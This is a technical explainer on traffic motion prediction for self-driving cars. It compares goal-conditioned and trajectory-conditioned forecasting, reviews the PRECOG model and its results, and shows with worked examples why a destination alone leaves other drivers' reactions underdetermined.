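# Conditioning traffic predictions on the ego vehicle's planned motion rather than only its goal

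## Why a car's forecasts of others depend on its own plan

Motion prediction is the task of forecasting where nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians (the other agents) will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car (the ego vehicle) uses these forecasts to plan its path. The other agents watch the car and adjust to it, so their motion depends partly on what it does. Some predictors don't account for this, while others take the ego vehicle's goal position or its full planned motion as input. The choice affects both how accurate the forecasts are and how the car drives.

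In an unprotected left turn, no green arrow holds back the oncoming traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting in the middle of the junction and an oncoming car is some way off. If the ego vehicle pulls out early and briskly, the other driver will probably slow down and let it cross. If it stays where it is, the other driver has no reason to slow down and drives through. Whether that driver will yield therefore has to be predicted separately for each action the ego vehicle might take. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, phrase the query a planner (the software that picks the ego vehicle's trajectory) needs to make as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

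### What goes into a forecast and what comes out

Let H be the ego vehicle's observations so far, which consist of the past tracks of all agents, the lane map, and the traffic lights. Let Y be the other agents' future positions up to the end of the forecast horizon, and let X be the ego vehicle's future positions over the same period. Four kinds of forecast recur in the literature.

- Marginal prediction, p(Y | H). Only the past goes in. Out comes a distribution over the other agents' futures, and it is the same distribution whatever the ego vehicle goes on to do.
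- Joint prediction, p(X, Y | H). The input is the same, but the output covers the whole scene, ego vehicle included, so each possible future pairs an ego trajectory with the behaviour of the others that goes with it.
- Goal-conditioned prediction, p(Y | H, g). The input also contains a goal g, a position the ego vehicle is to reach at the end of the horizon, with path and timing left open. The PRECOG model works this way.
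- Trajectory-conditioned prediction, p(Y | H, x). The input also contains a candidate trajectory x, the full sequence of future ego positions that the planner is considering. A different candidate gives a different forecast.

In practice the output is usually a handful of trajectories per agent, each with a probability attached.

These forecasts are close enough in form for one neural network to produce all of them. Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Transformer*, feed their network a grid with a row for every agent and a column for every time step, hide some of the cells, and train the network to fill them in. With all future cells hidden, the network does ordinary prediction. Uncovering the ego vehicle's goal state turns the task into goal-conditioned prediction, and uncovering one agent's entire row turns it into trajectory-conditioned prediction. They trained on each of these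 maskings a third of the time, and the network did about as well at ordinary prediction as one trained for that alone. (They use "marginal" in a neighbouring sense, for forecasts that treat every agent separately and may therefore put two cars in the same spot. For planning, what matters is whether the ego vehicle's future is left out.)

A line of probability theory connects the marginal forecast to the trajectory-conditioned one:

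p(Y | H) = Σₓ p(x | H) · p(Y | H, x)

The marginal forecast averages over everything the ego vehicle might do, weighted by how often drivers in its position do it. To illustrate with invented numbers for the left turn, suppose that in recorded traffic 30% of drivers in the ego vehicle's position turn and 70% wait, and that the oncoming driver yields to 80% of those who turn and 5% of those who wait. The marginal probability of yielding is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. A planner using this forecast would assume a 27.5% chance of yielding for both plans, although the chance is 80% if it turns and 5% if it waits. Tolstaya and colleagues similarly point out that predictors without an ego plan as input must either account implicitly for all possible ego actions or ignore interaction.

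A joint forecast can still be used to calculate how often the other driver yields when the ego vehicle turns. It gives "ego turns, other driver yields" a probability of 0.24, and dividing by the 0.3 for "ego turns" gives 80%. But that figure is based on drivers who chose to turn, and some of them may have done so because the oncoming car was already slowing. It can therefore differ from an interventional prediction, which estimates what happens if the ego vehicle is made to turn.

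### Predicting first and planning second

Engineers have mostly split automated driving into three steps. Perception detects and tracks objects in the camera and lidar data, prediction forecasts their motion, and planning picks a trajectory that avoids the forecast positions. Ngiam and colleagues trace this split to the belief that driving was too hard for a single learned system. They add that the split is harmless only if the steps are independent, and that prediction and planning are not. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), most systems still fit the ego vehicle's trajectory to forecasts of other road users without adjusting those forecasts to the ego vehicle's plan, which can make the car overly conservative.

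At the left turn, the predictor forecasts that the oncoming car will most likely drive through. The planner finds that turning would cause a collision under that forecast, so it keeps the ego vehicle waiting. When the cycle repeats with new observations, the ego vehicle has not moved, so the oncoming driver has had nothing to react to and the forecast does not change. After that car passes, the same thing happens with the one behind it. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) observe in *INTERACT* that forecasting independently of the plan amounts to assuming that nobody will react, and that more accurate forecasts cannot fix this.

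Research on robots in crowds suggests that accurate forecasts alone are not enough for planning. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem (later also called the "frozen robot" problem), in which the planner rates every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, and the robot stops. Forecasts become less certain with time, and after a few seconds the regions where people might be cover the whole floor. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that this uncertainty worsens the problem but is not its root cause. Suppose the planner knows exactly where every pedestrian will walk, and the cost of a robot path is its length plus penalties for collisions. Because the pedestrians' tracks and the floor area are fixed, each additional pedestrian takes up free space and none makes room for the robot.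 The cost of the lowest-cost path therefore rises as the crowd grows. Uncertainty raises it further by spreading the pedestrians' possible positions over more of the floor.

The argument depends on crowd density. Trautman acknowledges that better forecasts help in a sparse crowd. But if even a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, perfect forecasts of their tracks leave it no gap, even if every one of them would step aside. Real pedestrians do step aside, so Trautman proposed a joint forecast that counts the robot as one of the agents and multiplies the individual forecasts by a factor that makes near-collisions improbable. Trautman tested it in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* reproduces the results. The planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely in 63% of 126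 runs, and the best cooperative planner in 19% of 108. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, every planner consistently failed.

In the thesis, Trautman also considered forecasting the crowd conditional on the robot's trajectory, but rejected it. He argued that such a forecast assumes the robot controls the crowd and everyone will give way, and that a robot planning this way would be "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". The objection also applies to cars.

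Dense traffic resembles a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, and recent simulations show the same freezing there. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares several planners that share one predictor and one optimiser but use the forecasts differently. When merging into an occupied adjacent lane, the predict-then-plan version succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 75% for the paper's own method, which forecasts the others' reactions to many candidate trajectories. At unprotected left turns the deadlock rates were 15% and 5%, or three deadlocks against one in 20 runs. The paper reports 20 runs per scenario, but the merge rates are all multiples of a sixteenth, so they may come from fewer. On a motorway-style on-ramp, the predict-then-plan car averaged 1.5 metres per second, against 2.5 for the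 other method. Despite its excessive caution, it collided in 10% of runs, while the other method had no collisions.

### Planning with one's effect on other drivers

Early work on cars drew the opposite lesson from the usual pipeline: if other drivers react, the planner can use the reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modelled the human driver as someone who maximises a reward function, and estimated that function from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works back from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The planning problem then has one optimisation nested inside another. Write x₀ for the current state, u_R for the car's sequence of actions and u_H for the human's:

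u_H*(x₀, u_R) ≈ the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

The inner line gives the human's best response to a given plan of the car, and the outer line picks the plan whose response suits the car best. In a merge, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle slots in behind, whereas the nested planner merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake. It also produced manoeuvres nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at a four-way stop so that the other driver goes first. In a user study where people drove the other car, the planner seemed able to influence their driving as intended. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, later reported that planning with influence was more efficient than treating the person as an obstacle.

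The inner line treats the human's response as a function of the car's entire action sequence, as if the driver could already see what the car will do several seconds from now. Real drivers can see only what the car has done so far.

### Measuring how good a forecast is

The standard measures are distances between forecast and recorded positions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance averaged over all time steps of the horizon:

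ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

where ŷₜ is the forecast position at step t, yₜ the recorded one and T the number of steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. Since a predictor usually outputs several trajectories, benchmarks report minADE and minFDE, the error of whichever trajectory came closest. Probability-weighted ADE instead multiplies the ADE of each trajectory by the probability the predictor gave it and adds up the results.

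Suppose the oncoming driver at the left turn did in fact yield, and the predictor had offered two trajectories:

| Forecast | Probability | Error after 1, 2 and 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 0.2 | 0, 1, 2 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Driver goes on | 0.8 | 2, 6, 10 m | 6 m | 10 m |

Suppose a model predicts two trajectories, one with an average displacement error (ADE) of 1 metre and a probability of 0.2, and the other with an ADE of 6 metres and a probability of 0.8. The minADE is 1 metre, and the weighted ADE is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 metres. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the weighted ADE to 2 metres but leaves minADE at 1 metre. Information about the ego vehicle's plan often has this effect, because it changes which of the already predicted outcomes is likely. Tolstaya and colleagues chose weighted ADE as their main measure because minADE doesn't capture this change.

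For joint forecasts, the minimum average displacement error (minADE) is taken over whole scenes, so a model scores well only if one of its predicted futures is accurate for all the agents at once. On pairs of interacting vehicles over eight seconds, Ngiam and colleagues' network had a scene-level minADE of 1.72 metres when they trained it on joint futures, and 2.04 metres when they trained it agent by agent and paired up the trajectories afterwards.

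### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation compares a model's outputs with a recording, so nothing the model produces changes what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives in a simulator. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that each executed action then changes the next observation, so errors accumulate. The usual closed-loop scores are collision rate, the share of the route completed, and composites of these.

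Open-loop scores that measure only how closely a plan matches the recorded human path can disagree badly with closed-loop driving, where the planner controls the car. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) showed on nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs, that getting better at imitating the human path often makes a planner drive worse. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from episodes that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres) than plans from episodes the car completed (2.0 metres). Newer open-loop scores that also reward progress and safety agree better with closed-loop driving. Across eight driving systems, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop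 driving, though some systems still ranked differently on the two.

Those results concern the ego vehicle's own trajectory. Conditioned forecasts of other agents are harder to check, because a recording contains only the trajectory the ego vehicle actually drove. Researchers can compare the forecast for that trajectory with what happened, but they can't do the same for the other candidates the planner considers. A simulator can supply the missing reactions, but someone has to model the simulated drivers. Mustafa and colleagues used a simple driver model with settings from cooperative to uncooperative, so their merge rates depend on how readily that model gives way.

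## Conditioning on a destination: the PRECOG model

PRECOG (short for "prediction conditioned on goals") was an early attempt to forecast how a whole traffic scene responds when the ego vehicle heads for a given place. Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues (2019) built it in two parts. The first, ESP (Estimating Social-forecast Probabilities), forecasts all the vehicles in a scene and takes no goal as input. The second, PRECOG proper, is a search procedure built on ESP that looks for decisions that would take the ego vehicle to its goal in a way human drivers might.

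The search grew out of work on a single car. In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) trained a model on expert driving to assign a probability to any path. To reach a goal, they picked the path with the highest sum of two log-probabilities, one for how likely an expert would be to drive the path and one for how well its end matches the goal. The model received information about other vehicles only through the car's lidar scan. PRECOG extends the method to scenes in which the other drivers' next moves are uncertain and depend on the ego vehicle's.

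### The ESP forecaster

ESP produces a future scene one time step at a time. At step t, each agent a (the ego vehicle included) gets a new position on the ground plane:

Sₜᵃ = μᵃ(H, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁) + σᵃ(H, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁) · Zₜᵃ, with Zₜᵃ drawn from N(0, I)

H is again the observations so far, and S₁ to Sₜ₋₁ are the positions of all agents at the earlier future steps. Neural networks compute μ, the expected next position, and σ, a 2 × 2 matrix that sets the spread around it. Zₜᵃ is a pair of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. It is a latent variable, meaning it does not appear in the recorded data, and it represents whatever makes two drivers act differently in the same situation, such as their destinations or driving styles.

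The expected position starts from constant velocity, and the network only learns a correction m:

μₜᵃ = 2Sₜ₋₁ᵃ − Sₜ₋₂ᵃ + mₜᵃ

In an example with invented numbers, the oncoming car at the left turn was 10 metres along its lane two steps ago and 12 metres along it one step ago, so constant velocity puts it at 14. The ego vehicle has just edged into the junction, and the network's correction is −0.5, which gives an expected position μ of 13.5. If σ is 0.4, a draw of Z = 1 puts the car at 13.9 metres and a draw of Z = −1 puts it at 13.1. The car slows more in the second case, and the next step starts from the position drawn. Each step's distribution is a bell curve around μ, but small differences feed back into the networks, so after twenty steps the forecasts can split into separate outcomes, such as yielding and driving through.

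Agents react to each other with a delay of one step. The oncoming car's position at step t depends on where the ego vehicle was up to step t−1, and within a step the agents move independently. The probability of a whole scene is therefore a product over time steps and agents:

q(S | H) = Πₜ Πₐ N(Sₜᵃ; μₜᵃ, Σₜᵃ), where Σₜᵃ = σₜᵃ(σₜᵃ)ᵀ

Distelzweig and colleagues (2026) use a predictor that factorises the future in the same way, but with discrete motion segments instead of continuous positions.

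The networks take two seconds of past positions and a lidar scan, and turn the scan into a map of features in half-metre cells. For each agent, they look up the features around its latest predicted position and use its position relative to every other agent. They use the ego vehicle's lidar for all agents, which is a simplification because the other drivers see the junction from different positions.

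The update can also be inverted. Given a recorded scene, Z = σ⁻¹(S − μ) recovers the one set of latent values that would have produced it. ESP can therefore compute an exact probability for any scene, and it is trained to make the recorded scenes as probable as possible. Many other generative forecasters of the time could produce samples but not compute their probabilities, which the search for a goal-reaching plan requires.

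To test whether the reactions matter, Rhinehart and colleagues constructed a small example in which a human driver turns left across a robot's path half the time and otherwise goes straight. The robot gives way if the human turns. The researchers compared ESP with R2P2-MA, a version of an earlier model that forecasts every agent's future separately. Both fitted the training data about equally well by likelihood, but half of R2P2-MA's sampled scenes ended in a crash. In ESP's samples, the robot gave way when the human turned.

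The advantage was smaller in recorded traffic. The score is the squared distance between forecast and recording in square metres, averaged over agents and time steps, for the best of 12 sampled scenes. On nuScenes, a set of real urban recordings, ESP scored 1.705 against R2P2-MA's 2.055 with three agents, with standard errors of about 0.09 each. The scores were 1.325 and 1.336 with two agents, and 3.266 and 3.311 with five, differences well within the standard errors. Even without any goal, modelling how agents react to each other improved the forecasts little on most of the real data.

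*Multiple Futures Prediction* (Tang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) soon outperformed ESP on the PRECOG paper's own simulated data. In a town absent from training, with five agents, its error was 0.290, compared with 0.435 for ESP's best version. The model draws one latent value per agent for the whole horizon, on the assumption that an intention such as turning right lasts for several seconds.

### Searching for decisions that reach the goal

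ESP gives each agent its own latent variables, so a user can set one agent's values by hand and leave the rest random. Setting the ego vehicle's values amounts to deciding how it drives. The other agents' values are still drawn from N(0, I), so the ego vehicle influences those agents only through the positions it has already taken up. Conditioning on the ego vehicle's goal therefore does not raise the probability that an oncoming driver was already about to yield.

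PRECOG chooses the ego latents z_ego by maximising

L(z_ego) = E[ log q(S | H) + log p(g | S) ]

The average E runs over the other agents' random latents, and S is the scene that ESP generates from z_ego and those draws. The log-prior, log q(S | H), is high when the whole scene looks like recorded traffic. The goal likelihood is a Gaussian around the ego vehicle's final position. With the variance of 0.1 that Rhinehart and colleagues used,

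log p(g | S) = −‖g − S_T(ego)‖² / 0.2 + constant

A plan that ends one metre from the goal loses 5 points, which makes it about 150 times less likely. One that ends 30 centimetres away loses less than half a point. The goal therefore pulls the plan strongly towards a point at a fixed time, but the plan can miss it slightly if hitting it exactly would require unusual driving.

The log-prior covers every agent, including the ego vehicle. Rhinehart and colleagues considered scoring only the ego vehicle's path, but then a plan could score well because it was probable for the ego vehicle, even if it forced another driver into a dangerous position. The joint prior gives such a scene a low probability, so the plan scores badly.

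Taking the logarithm before averaging also changes which plan wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene given the goal is proportional to q(S | H) · p(g | S). PRECOG maximises the average of this product's logarithm over the others' possible behaviour, rather than the average of the product itself. The average of the logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The stated reason for this choice was numerical, since a single lucky sample would otherwise dominate. Suppose the oncoming driver is equally likely to yield or to go on. Pressing ahead scores 0.9 if the driver yields and 0.0001 if not, while edging forward scores 0.3 and 0.2. The plain averages, 0.45 and 0.25, favour pressing ahead. The averages of the logarithms, about −4.7 and −1.4, favour edging forward, because a plan that fails badly under one reaction loses more than it gains under the other.

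The search runs as follows.

1. Draw several candidate sets of ego latents and start from the best one.
2. Draw 12 sets of latents for the other agents.
3. Generate the 12 scenes that result and average their scores.
4. Adjust the ego latents along the gradient of that average, leaving the other agents' latents alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws until ten rounds bring no improvement, and keep the best ego latents.
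6. Draw new latents for the others and generate scenes again. These scenes are the goal-conditioned forecast.

PRECOG finds one high-scoring sequence of ego decisions for reaching the goal g and forecasts how the other agents respond to it. A full goal-conditioned forecast p(Y | H, g) would instead average over all the ways drivers reach g, fast or slow, early or late.

### A fixed sequence of decisions is not a fixed path

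The ego trajectory varies from sample to sample even when z_ego is fixed. H and the first latent value determine the ego vehicle's first position. Its second position depends on μ and σ, which depend on the other cars' random positions after the first step, so the ego path varies from then on.

At the left turn, a slightly positive latent value can be read as "go a little further than a typical driver would here". If the oncoming car brakes, a typical driver starts to turn, and the ego vehicle turns slightly faster. If the oncoming car keeps its speed, a typical driver waits, and the ego vehicle stops a little further into the junction. The same latents therefore produce different paths depending on what the oncoming car does. PRECOG optimises something closer to a rule for responding than to a route, and it never uses a candidate trajectory in the sense of trajectory-conditioned prediction.

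In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) write the ego vehicle's next position as a function of everyone's positions so far, with the latent value as its parameter. Choosing the latents therefore means choosing a policy, which they call a contingent plan. A planner that searches for one fixed path can't make its plan depend on what the oncoming driver does, so its safest choice at the left turn is to wait until that driver has passed.

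### How much the goal improved the forecasts

Rhinehart and colleagues tested PRECOG on two datasets. In the CARLA driving simulator, they ran the built-in autopilot among 100 other vehicles for over 900 episodes, producing 60,701 training examples and 7,567 test examples, each with two seconds of future motion. The nuScenes data came from 850 real drives of 20 seconds each, with four seconds of future motion per example. They trained separate models for two, three, four and five agents. The two-agent model covers the ego vehicle and the car closest to it.

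The goal was the position that the ego vehicle actually reached at the end of the recording. In real driving, traffic may keep the vehicle from reaching its planned position on time, so this is a favourable test. It isolates how much knowing the ego vehicle's end point improves the forecast. The table compares ESP without a goal to PRECOG with one. Errors are in square metres, ± one standard error.

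| Data, agents | Goal given? | All agents | Ego vehicle | Nearest other car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 2 | no | 1.094 ± 0.053 | 0.955 ± 0.057 | 1.233 ± 0.078 |
| | yes | 0.514 ± 0.037 | 0.158 ± 0.016 | 0.871 ± 0.070 |
| nuScenes, 3 | no | 1.511 ± 0.077 | 1.128 ± 0.061 | 1.543 ± 0.118 |
| | yes | 1.016 ± 0.062 | 0.121 ± 0.005 | 1.320 ± 0.105 |
| nuScenes, 5 | no | 2.921 ± 0.175 | 1.861 ± 0.109 | 2.369 ± 0.188 |
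| | yes | 2.508 ± 0.152 | 0.149 ± 0.021 | 2.324 ± 0.187 |
| CARLA, 2 | no | 0.337 ± 0.013 | 0.196 ± 0.009 | 0.478 ± 0.024 |
| | yes | 0.241 ± 0.012 | 0.055 ± 0.003 | 0.426 ± 0.024 |
| CARLA, 5 | no | 0.718 ± 0.012 | 0.340 ± 0.011 | 0.759 ± 0.024 |
| | yes | 0.640 ± 0.011 | 0.066 ± 0.003 | 0.741 ± 0.024 |

On nuScenes with two agents, the error over all agents falls by more than half, but 69% of that improvement comes from the ego vehicle. This is unsurprising because the model is given that car's destination. With five agents, the ego vehicle's share rises to 83%. The last column matters more for forecasting other people. The nearest car's error drops by 29% with two agents, 14% with three and 2% with five.

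Most of these gains are hard to tell from noise, given the standard errors. For the nearest car on nuScenes with two agents, the drop of 0.362 is about three and a half times the standard error of the difference (0.105, treating the two measurements as independent). With five agents, the drop is 0.045 and the standard error of the difference is about 0.27. Of the 20 such comparisons for cars other than the ego vehicle, across both datasets and all agent counts, only the nuScenes two-agent result exceeds two standard errors, although the error fell in all 20. The models with and without a goal ran on the same test scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison would be more precise than one based on these figures.

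A few hard scenes also account for much of the mean error. For the version of ESP that handles a varying number of cars, the mean error on nuScenes with five agents was 2.93, but the median was 1.31.

Another reason for caution is that giving the ego vehicle a goal can lower the other cars' recorded errors even when their forecasts stay the same. The error of each car comes from whichever of the 12 sampled scenes fits best overall. Suppose there are only two samples. In one, the ego vehicle's error is 1 and the other car's is 4. In the other, the errors are 6 and 1. Without a goal, the first sample fits best, and the other car's recorded error is 4. If the ego vehicle is pinned to its true end point, its error is close to 0 in both samples. The second sample then fits best, and the other car's recorded error drops to 1, although its forecasts have not changed. Tang and Salakhutdinov give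 a related warning that best-of-several scores can be overly optimistic because they use the recording itself to pick the best sample.

This effect should weaken as the number of agents grows, because the ego vehicle's error makes up half of the overall score with two agents but only a fifth with five. The measured gains for the nearest car do shrink as agents are added. There is no obvious reason for a real reaction to the ego vehicle to disappear when the model includes three more cars, although busier scenes may differ in other respects. Some of the 29% is therefore probably an artefact of the scoring, but the published figures don't show how much.

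Rhinehart and colleagues attribute the gains to the ego vehicle's influence on other cars, which they say is strongest for the closest car, so predictions for that car usually improve the most. This was true in three of the six settings with more than one other car. On nuScenes with five agents, predictions improved by 0.158 for the second-closest car and by 0.045 for the closest.

Scoring alone can't explain the improvement in PRECOG's forecasts for other cars, though. The PRECOG paper also tests DESIRE, an older forecaster, with a goal added by training a small network to guess the ego vehicle's latent values from its end point. On nuScenes with two agents, this cut the ego vehicle's error from 3.002 to 0.456 but raised the other car's error from 3.613 to 8.600. If pinning the ego vehicle were enough to improve the other car's score, DESIRE's score for that car should have improved too.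 PRECOG at least responds to the goal without making the rest of the forecast worse.

The evidence suggests that knowing where the ego vehicle will be in a few seconds helps a lot in predicting its own motion but, on average over ordinary recorded traffic, helps only slightly in predicting the motion of the cars around it. Averages can hide the scenes that matter for planning. In one nuScenes scene, the model predicts that a stopped car will move if the ego vehicle moves ahead and makes space, and that it will stay if the ego vehicle stays stopped. The recording can confirm only one of these predictions. A destination also leaves the route and timing mostly unspecified, which limits how much it can help predict what other cars will do.

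### Forecasts that nobody drove

The experiments tested only forecasting. Rhinehart and colleagues computed the plans offline and compared the resulting scenes with recordings. They did not execute the plans on a vehicle, which they considered outside the paper's scope. Because the evaluation was open-loop, we can't tell from the numbers above whether a car that followed PRECOG's plans would drive well.

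*Contingencies from Observations* took that step two years later, in CARLA. It adapted ESP and used nearly the same objective, with an optional penalty for breaking set constraints. The car replanned after each step, using new observations. In the three scenarios (a left turn, overtaking on a highway and a right turn), the other driver gave way only some of the time. A run counted as near-expert if the car reached the goal as fast as an expert would, without a near-collision. The contingent planner was near-expert in 82 of 90 runs. A planner that committed to one fixed ego path reached the goal in all 90 but was near-expert in none, because it always waited. A third planner chose the other driver's path along with its own, as if it controlled both. It was near-expert in 30 runs and had near-collisions whenever the other driver did not give way.

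The planners differed in more than one respect, and hand-written rules produced both the training data and the other drivers' behaviour, so the training data already contained the kinds of reaction the model would face. Within those limits, the result supports the idea that a plan should consist of decisions that respond to other drivers. It does not measure what the goal adds to a forecast, since every planner had the same goal.

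Later models kept the destination as an input but dropped the search. Ngiam and colleagues give the goal directly to a trained network, which produces the forecast in one pass. They checked this mode only by looking at examples, such as one where the ego vehicle pulls to the side of a narrow passage to let an oncoming car through, and they report no error figures for it.

*ParkDiffusion++* (Wei, Rehr and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to car parks, where there are few lanes to guide a forecast. One network proposes six possible end points for the ego vehicle, and another jointly forecasts the motion of all agents over four seconds for each end point. The data do not show what would have happened at end points the driver did not choose, so the method generates training targets for them. A slowly updated copy of the forecasting network predicts the scene for an unchosen end point, a separate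 network adjusts that forecast to make collisions less likely, and the main network learns to reproduce the result. Adding this training procedure cut the minADE on parking data from 0.32 to 0.29 metres, and the share of forecast scenes with a collision from 5% to 3%.

Those scores cover only the end point the driver chose. For the others, the training targets come from the model itself and from a rule against collisions, so a prediction that a pedestrian will step aside may reflect the rule more than how pedestrians behave. Wei and colleagues list the difference between such offline training and closed-loop driving among the limitations of their method.

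## What a destination leaves open

A goal leaves open whether the ego vehicle covers most of the distance early or late, and other drivers would respond differently in the two cases. Because the goal g is simply the last point of the trajectory x, the averaging that produced the marginal forecast happens again, this time over the trajectories that end at g:

p(Y | H, g) = ∫ p(Y | H, x) · p(x | H, g) dx

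The weight p(x | H, g) is how often drivers in the ego vehicle's position take trajectory x, among those who end up at g. (An integral replaces the earlier sum because trajectories vary continuously.)

### Same end point, opposite order

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight through an intersection while another car approaches from the side. Their lanes meet at a conflict point 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, whose goal is to be 60 metres ahead of its current position after six seconds. Under plan A, it drives at 14 metres per second for three seconds and then at 6 metres per second for three more. Plan B reverses the two speeds. Both plans cover 42 + 18 = 60 metres along the same lane.

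Under plan A, the ego vehicle reaches the conflict point after 40/14 = 2.86 seconds. Under plan B, it has covered 18 metres when it speeds up, and the remaining 22 metres take 1.57 seconds, so it arrives after 4.57 seconds. The crossing car, if it keeps its speed, arrives after 3.7 seconds. At that moment the ego vehicle is about 6 metres past the conflict point under plan A and about 12 metres short of it under plan B.

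Suppose the crossing driver yields to plan A 90% of the time and to plan B 10% of the time, and drivers who make this crossing choose the two plans equally often. The goal-conditioned probability of yielding is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is wrong for both plans. A planner evaluating plan A would estimate a 50% chance that the other car won't yield, when the true chance is 10%, and might abandon a crossing that would have gone smoothly. For plan B, it would expect the other car to yield half the time, when that car yields only 10% of the time.

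More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because 0.5 is the correct forecast given only the goal. That forecast also depends on how often other drivers choose each plan. If 80% of them chose plan A, the forecast would be 0.74 for both plans, even though the crossing driver would respond to each plan as before.

The problem remains under realistic limits on acceleration and braking. If the ego vehicle starts at 10 metres per second under both plans and never accelerates or brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, it can still reach the conflict point after 3.4 seconds by speeding up first, or after 4.5 seconds by braking first. Either way, it can be 60 metres from its starting point at six seconds. The crossing car still arrives at the conflict point between the ego vehicle's two possible arrival times.

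### Measuring what the goal leaves out

Information theory has a measure for this gap, the conditional mutual information between the others' future and the ego trajectory, given the goal:

I(Y; X | H, g) = E[ KL( p(Y | H, x) ‖ p(Y | H, g) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits a forecaster loses by using the distribution on the right when the one on the left is true. E averages over the trajectories drivers take to g. In the example, a forecast of 0.5 leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the crossing car will yield. Knowing the plan reduces this to 0.469 bits, the uncertainty of a 90:10 split, so a forecast from the goal alone loses 0.531 bits.

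The measure is zero only when other road users respond the same way to every trajectory that drivers take to g. In that case, a predictor given the goal gains nothing from the rest of the plan.

A small mutual information can hide a large error, because it weights each plan by how often human drivers choose it, and a planner may consider plans that people rarely choose. Suppose 99% of drivers choose plan A. The goal-conditioned forecast is then 0.892, and the mutual information is only 0.025 bits. But a planner that evaluates plan B also gets 0.892, when the true probability is 0.1, and the divergence for that plan is 2.4 bits. Recorded traffic could therefore show almost no benefit from adding the trajectory even though the goal-conditioned forecast is badly wrong for a plan the car is considering.

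### Averaging over paths and committing to one

Some goal-conditioned models, such as Rhinehart and colleagues' PRECOG, choose one sequence of ego decisions instead of averaging over the possible ones. If drivers slightly preferred plan A at the intersection, a model that chose the most likely way of reaching the goal would pick plan A and forecast a 90% chance of yielding.

That forecast is right if the ego vehicle drives plan A, but it is off by 80 percentage points if a separate planner chooses plan B, compared with 40 for the averaged forecast. If the planner picks each plan half the time, the expected log loss (the average of −log₂ of the probability the forecast gave to what happened) is 0.47 bits for the forecast conditioned on the trajectory, 1 bit for the averaged forecast and 1.74 bits for the forecast that assumes plan A.

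A planner can avoid the mismatch by driving the path that the forecast assumed, as happens when a single search produces both the path and the forecast. But it then has no forecast for plan B, so it can't tell whether plan B would have been better. If the forecast is averaged over the plans, every plan leaves an error, because none of them produces a 50% chance of yielding.

A network that outputs several whole scenes is less prone to both problems. The Scene Transformer of Ngiam and colleagues outputs six. Given only a goal, it could place the ego vehicle ahead of the crossing car in one scene and behind it in another, and a planner could take the response from whichever scene resembles its candidate plan. But the six scenes also have to represent everything else that is uncertain about the junction, so they might not include one that resembles the plan.

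### Between a goal and a trajectory

A trajectory consists of a path, the line the car follows across the ground, and a speed profile, which gives the distance covered along that line at each moment. The information that a goal leaves out splits the same way:

I(Y; X | H, g) = I(Y; path | H, g) + I(Y; speed profile | H, g, path)

At the intersection, the path term is zero because both plans follow the same lane, and the speed profile accounts for all 0.531 bits. This is probably common on marked roads, where the end point usually identifies the lane. In an open car park, the path matters more because a car can pass a pedestrian on either side and finish in the same spot.

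Researchers have conditioned forecasts on inputs that specify more than the ego vehicle's goal but less than its full planned motion. The table lists some options and what a predictor could infer from each about when the vehicle reaches the conflict point.

| Input about the ego vehicle | Arrival under plan A | Arrival under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Lane path, no timing | unknown | unknown |
| Position at 6 s | before 6 s | before 6 s |
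| Lane path and position at 6 s | before 6 s | before 6 s |
| One position per second | between 2 and 3 s | between 4 and 5 s |
| Path with full speed profile | 2.86 s | 4.57 s |

*What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues, 2020) presents WIMP, a model that receives a polyline, a string of points along the centre of the lanes that a car might follow. At each step, WIMP finds the point on the polyline nearest to the car, guesses roughly where the car will be some steps later, and uses the stretch in between to predict the next position. The polyline specifies the car's route but not when the car reaches each point.

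The polyline belongs to the car whose motion WIMP forecasts, not to the ego vehicle. A planner can use WIMP to forecast how an oncoming car would move if it turned left across the ego vehicle's path, a dangerous possibility that the usual forecast might omit. That differs from forecasting how the oncoming car would respond to the ego vehicle.

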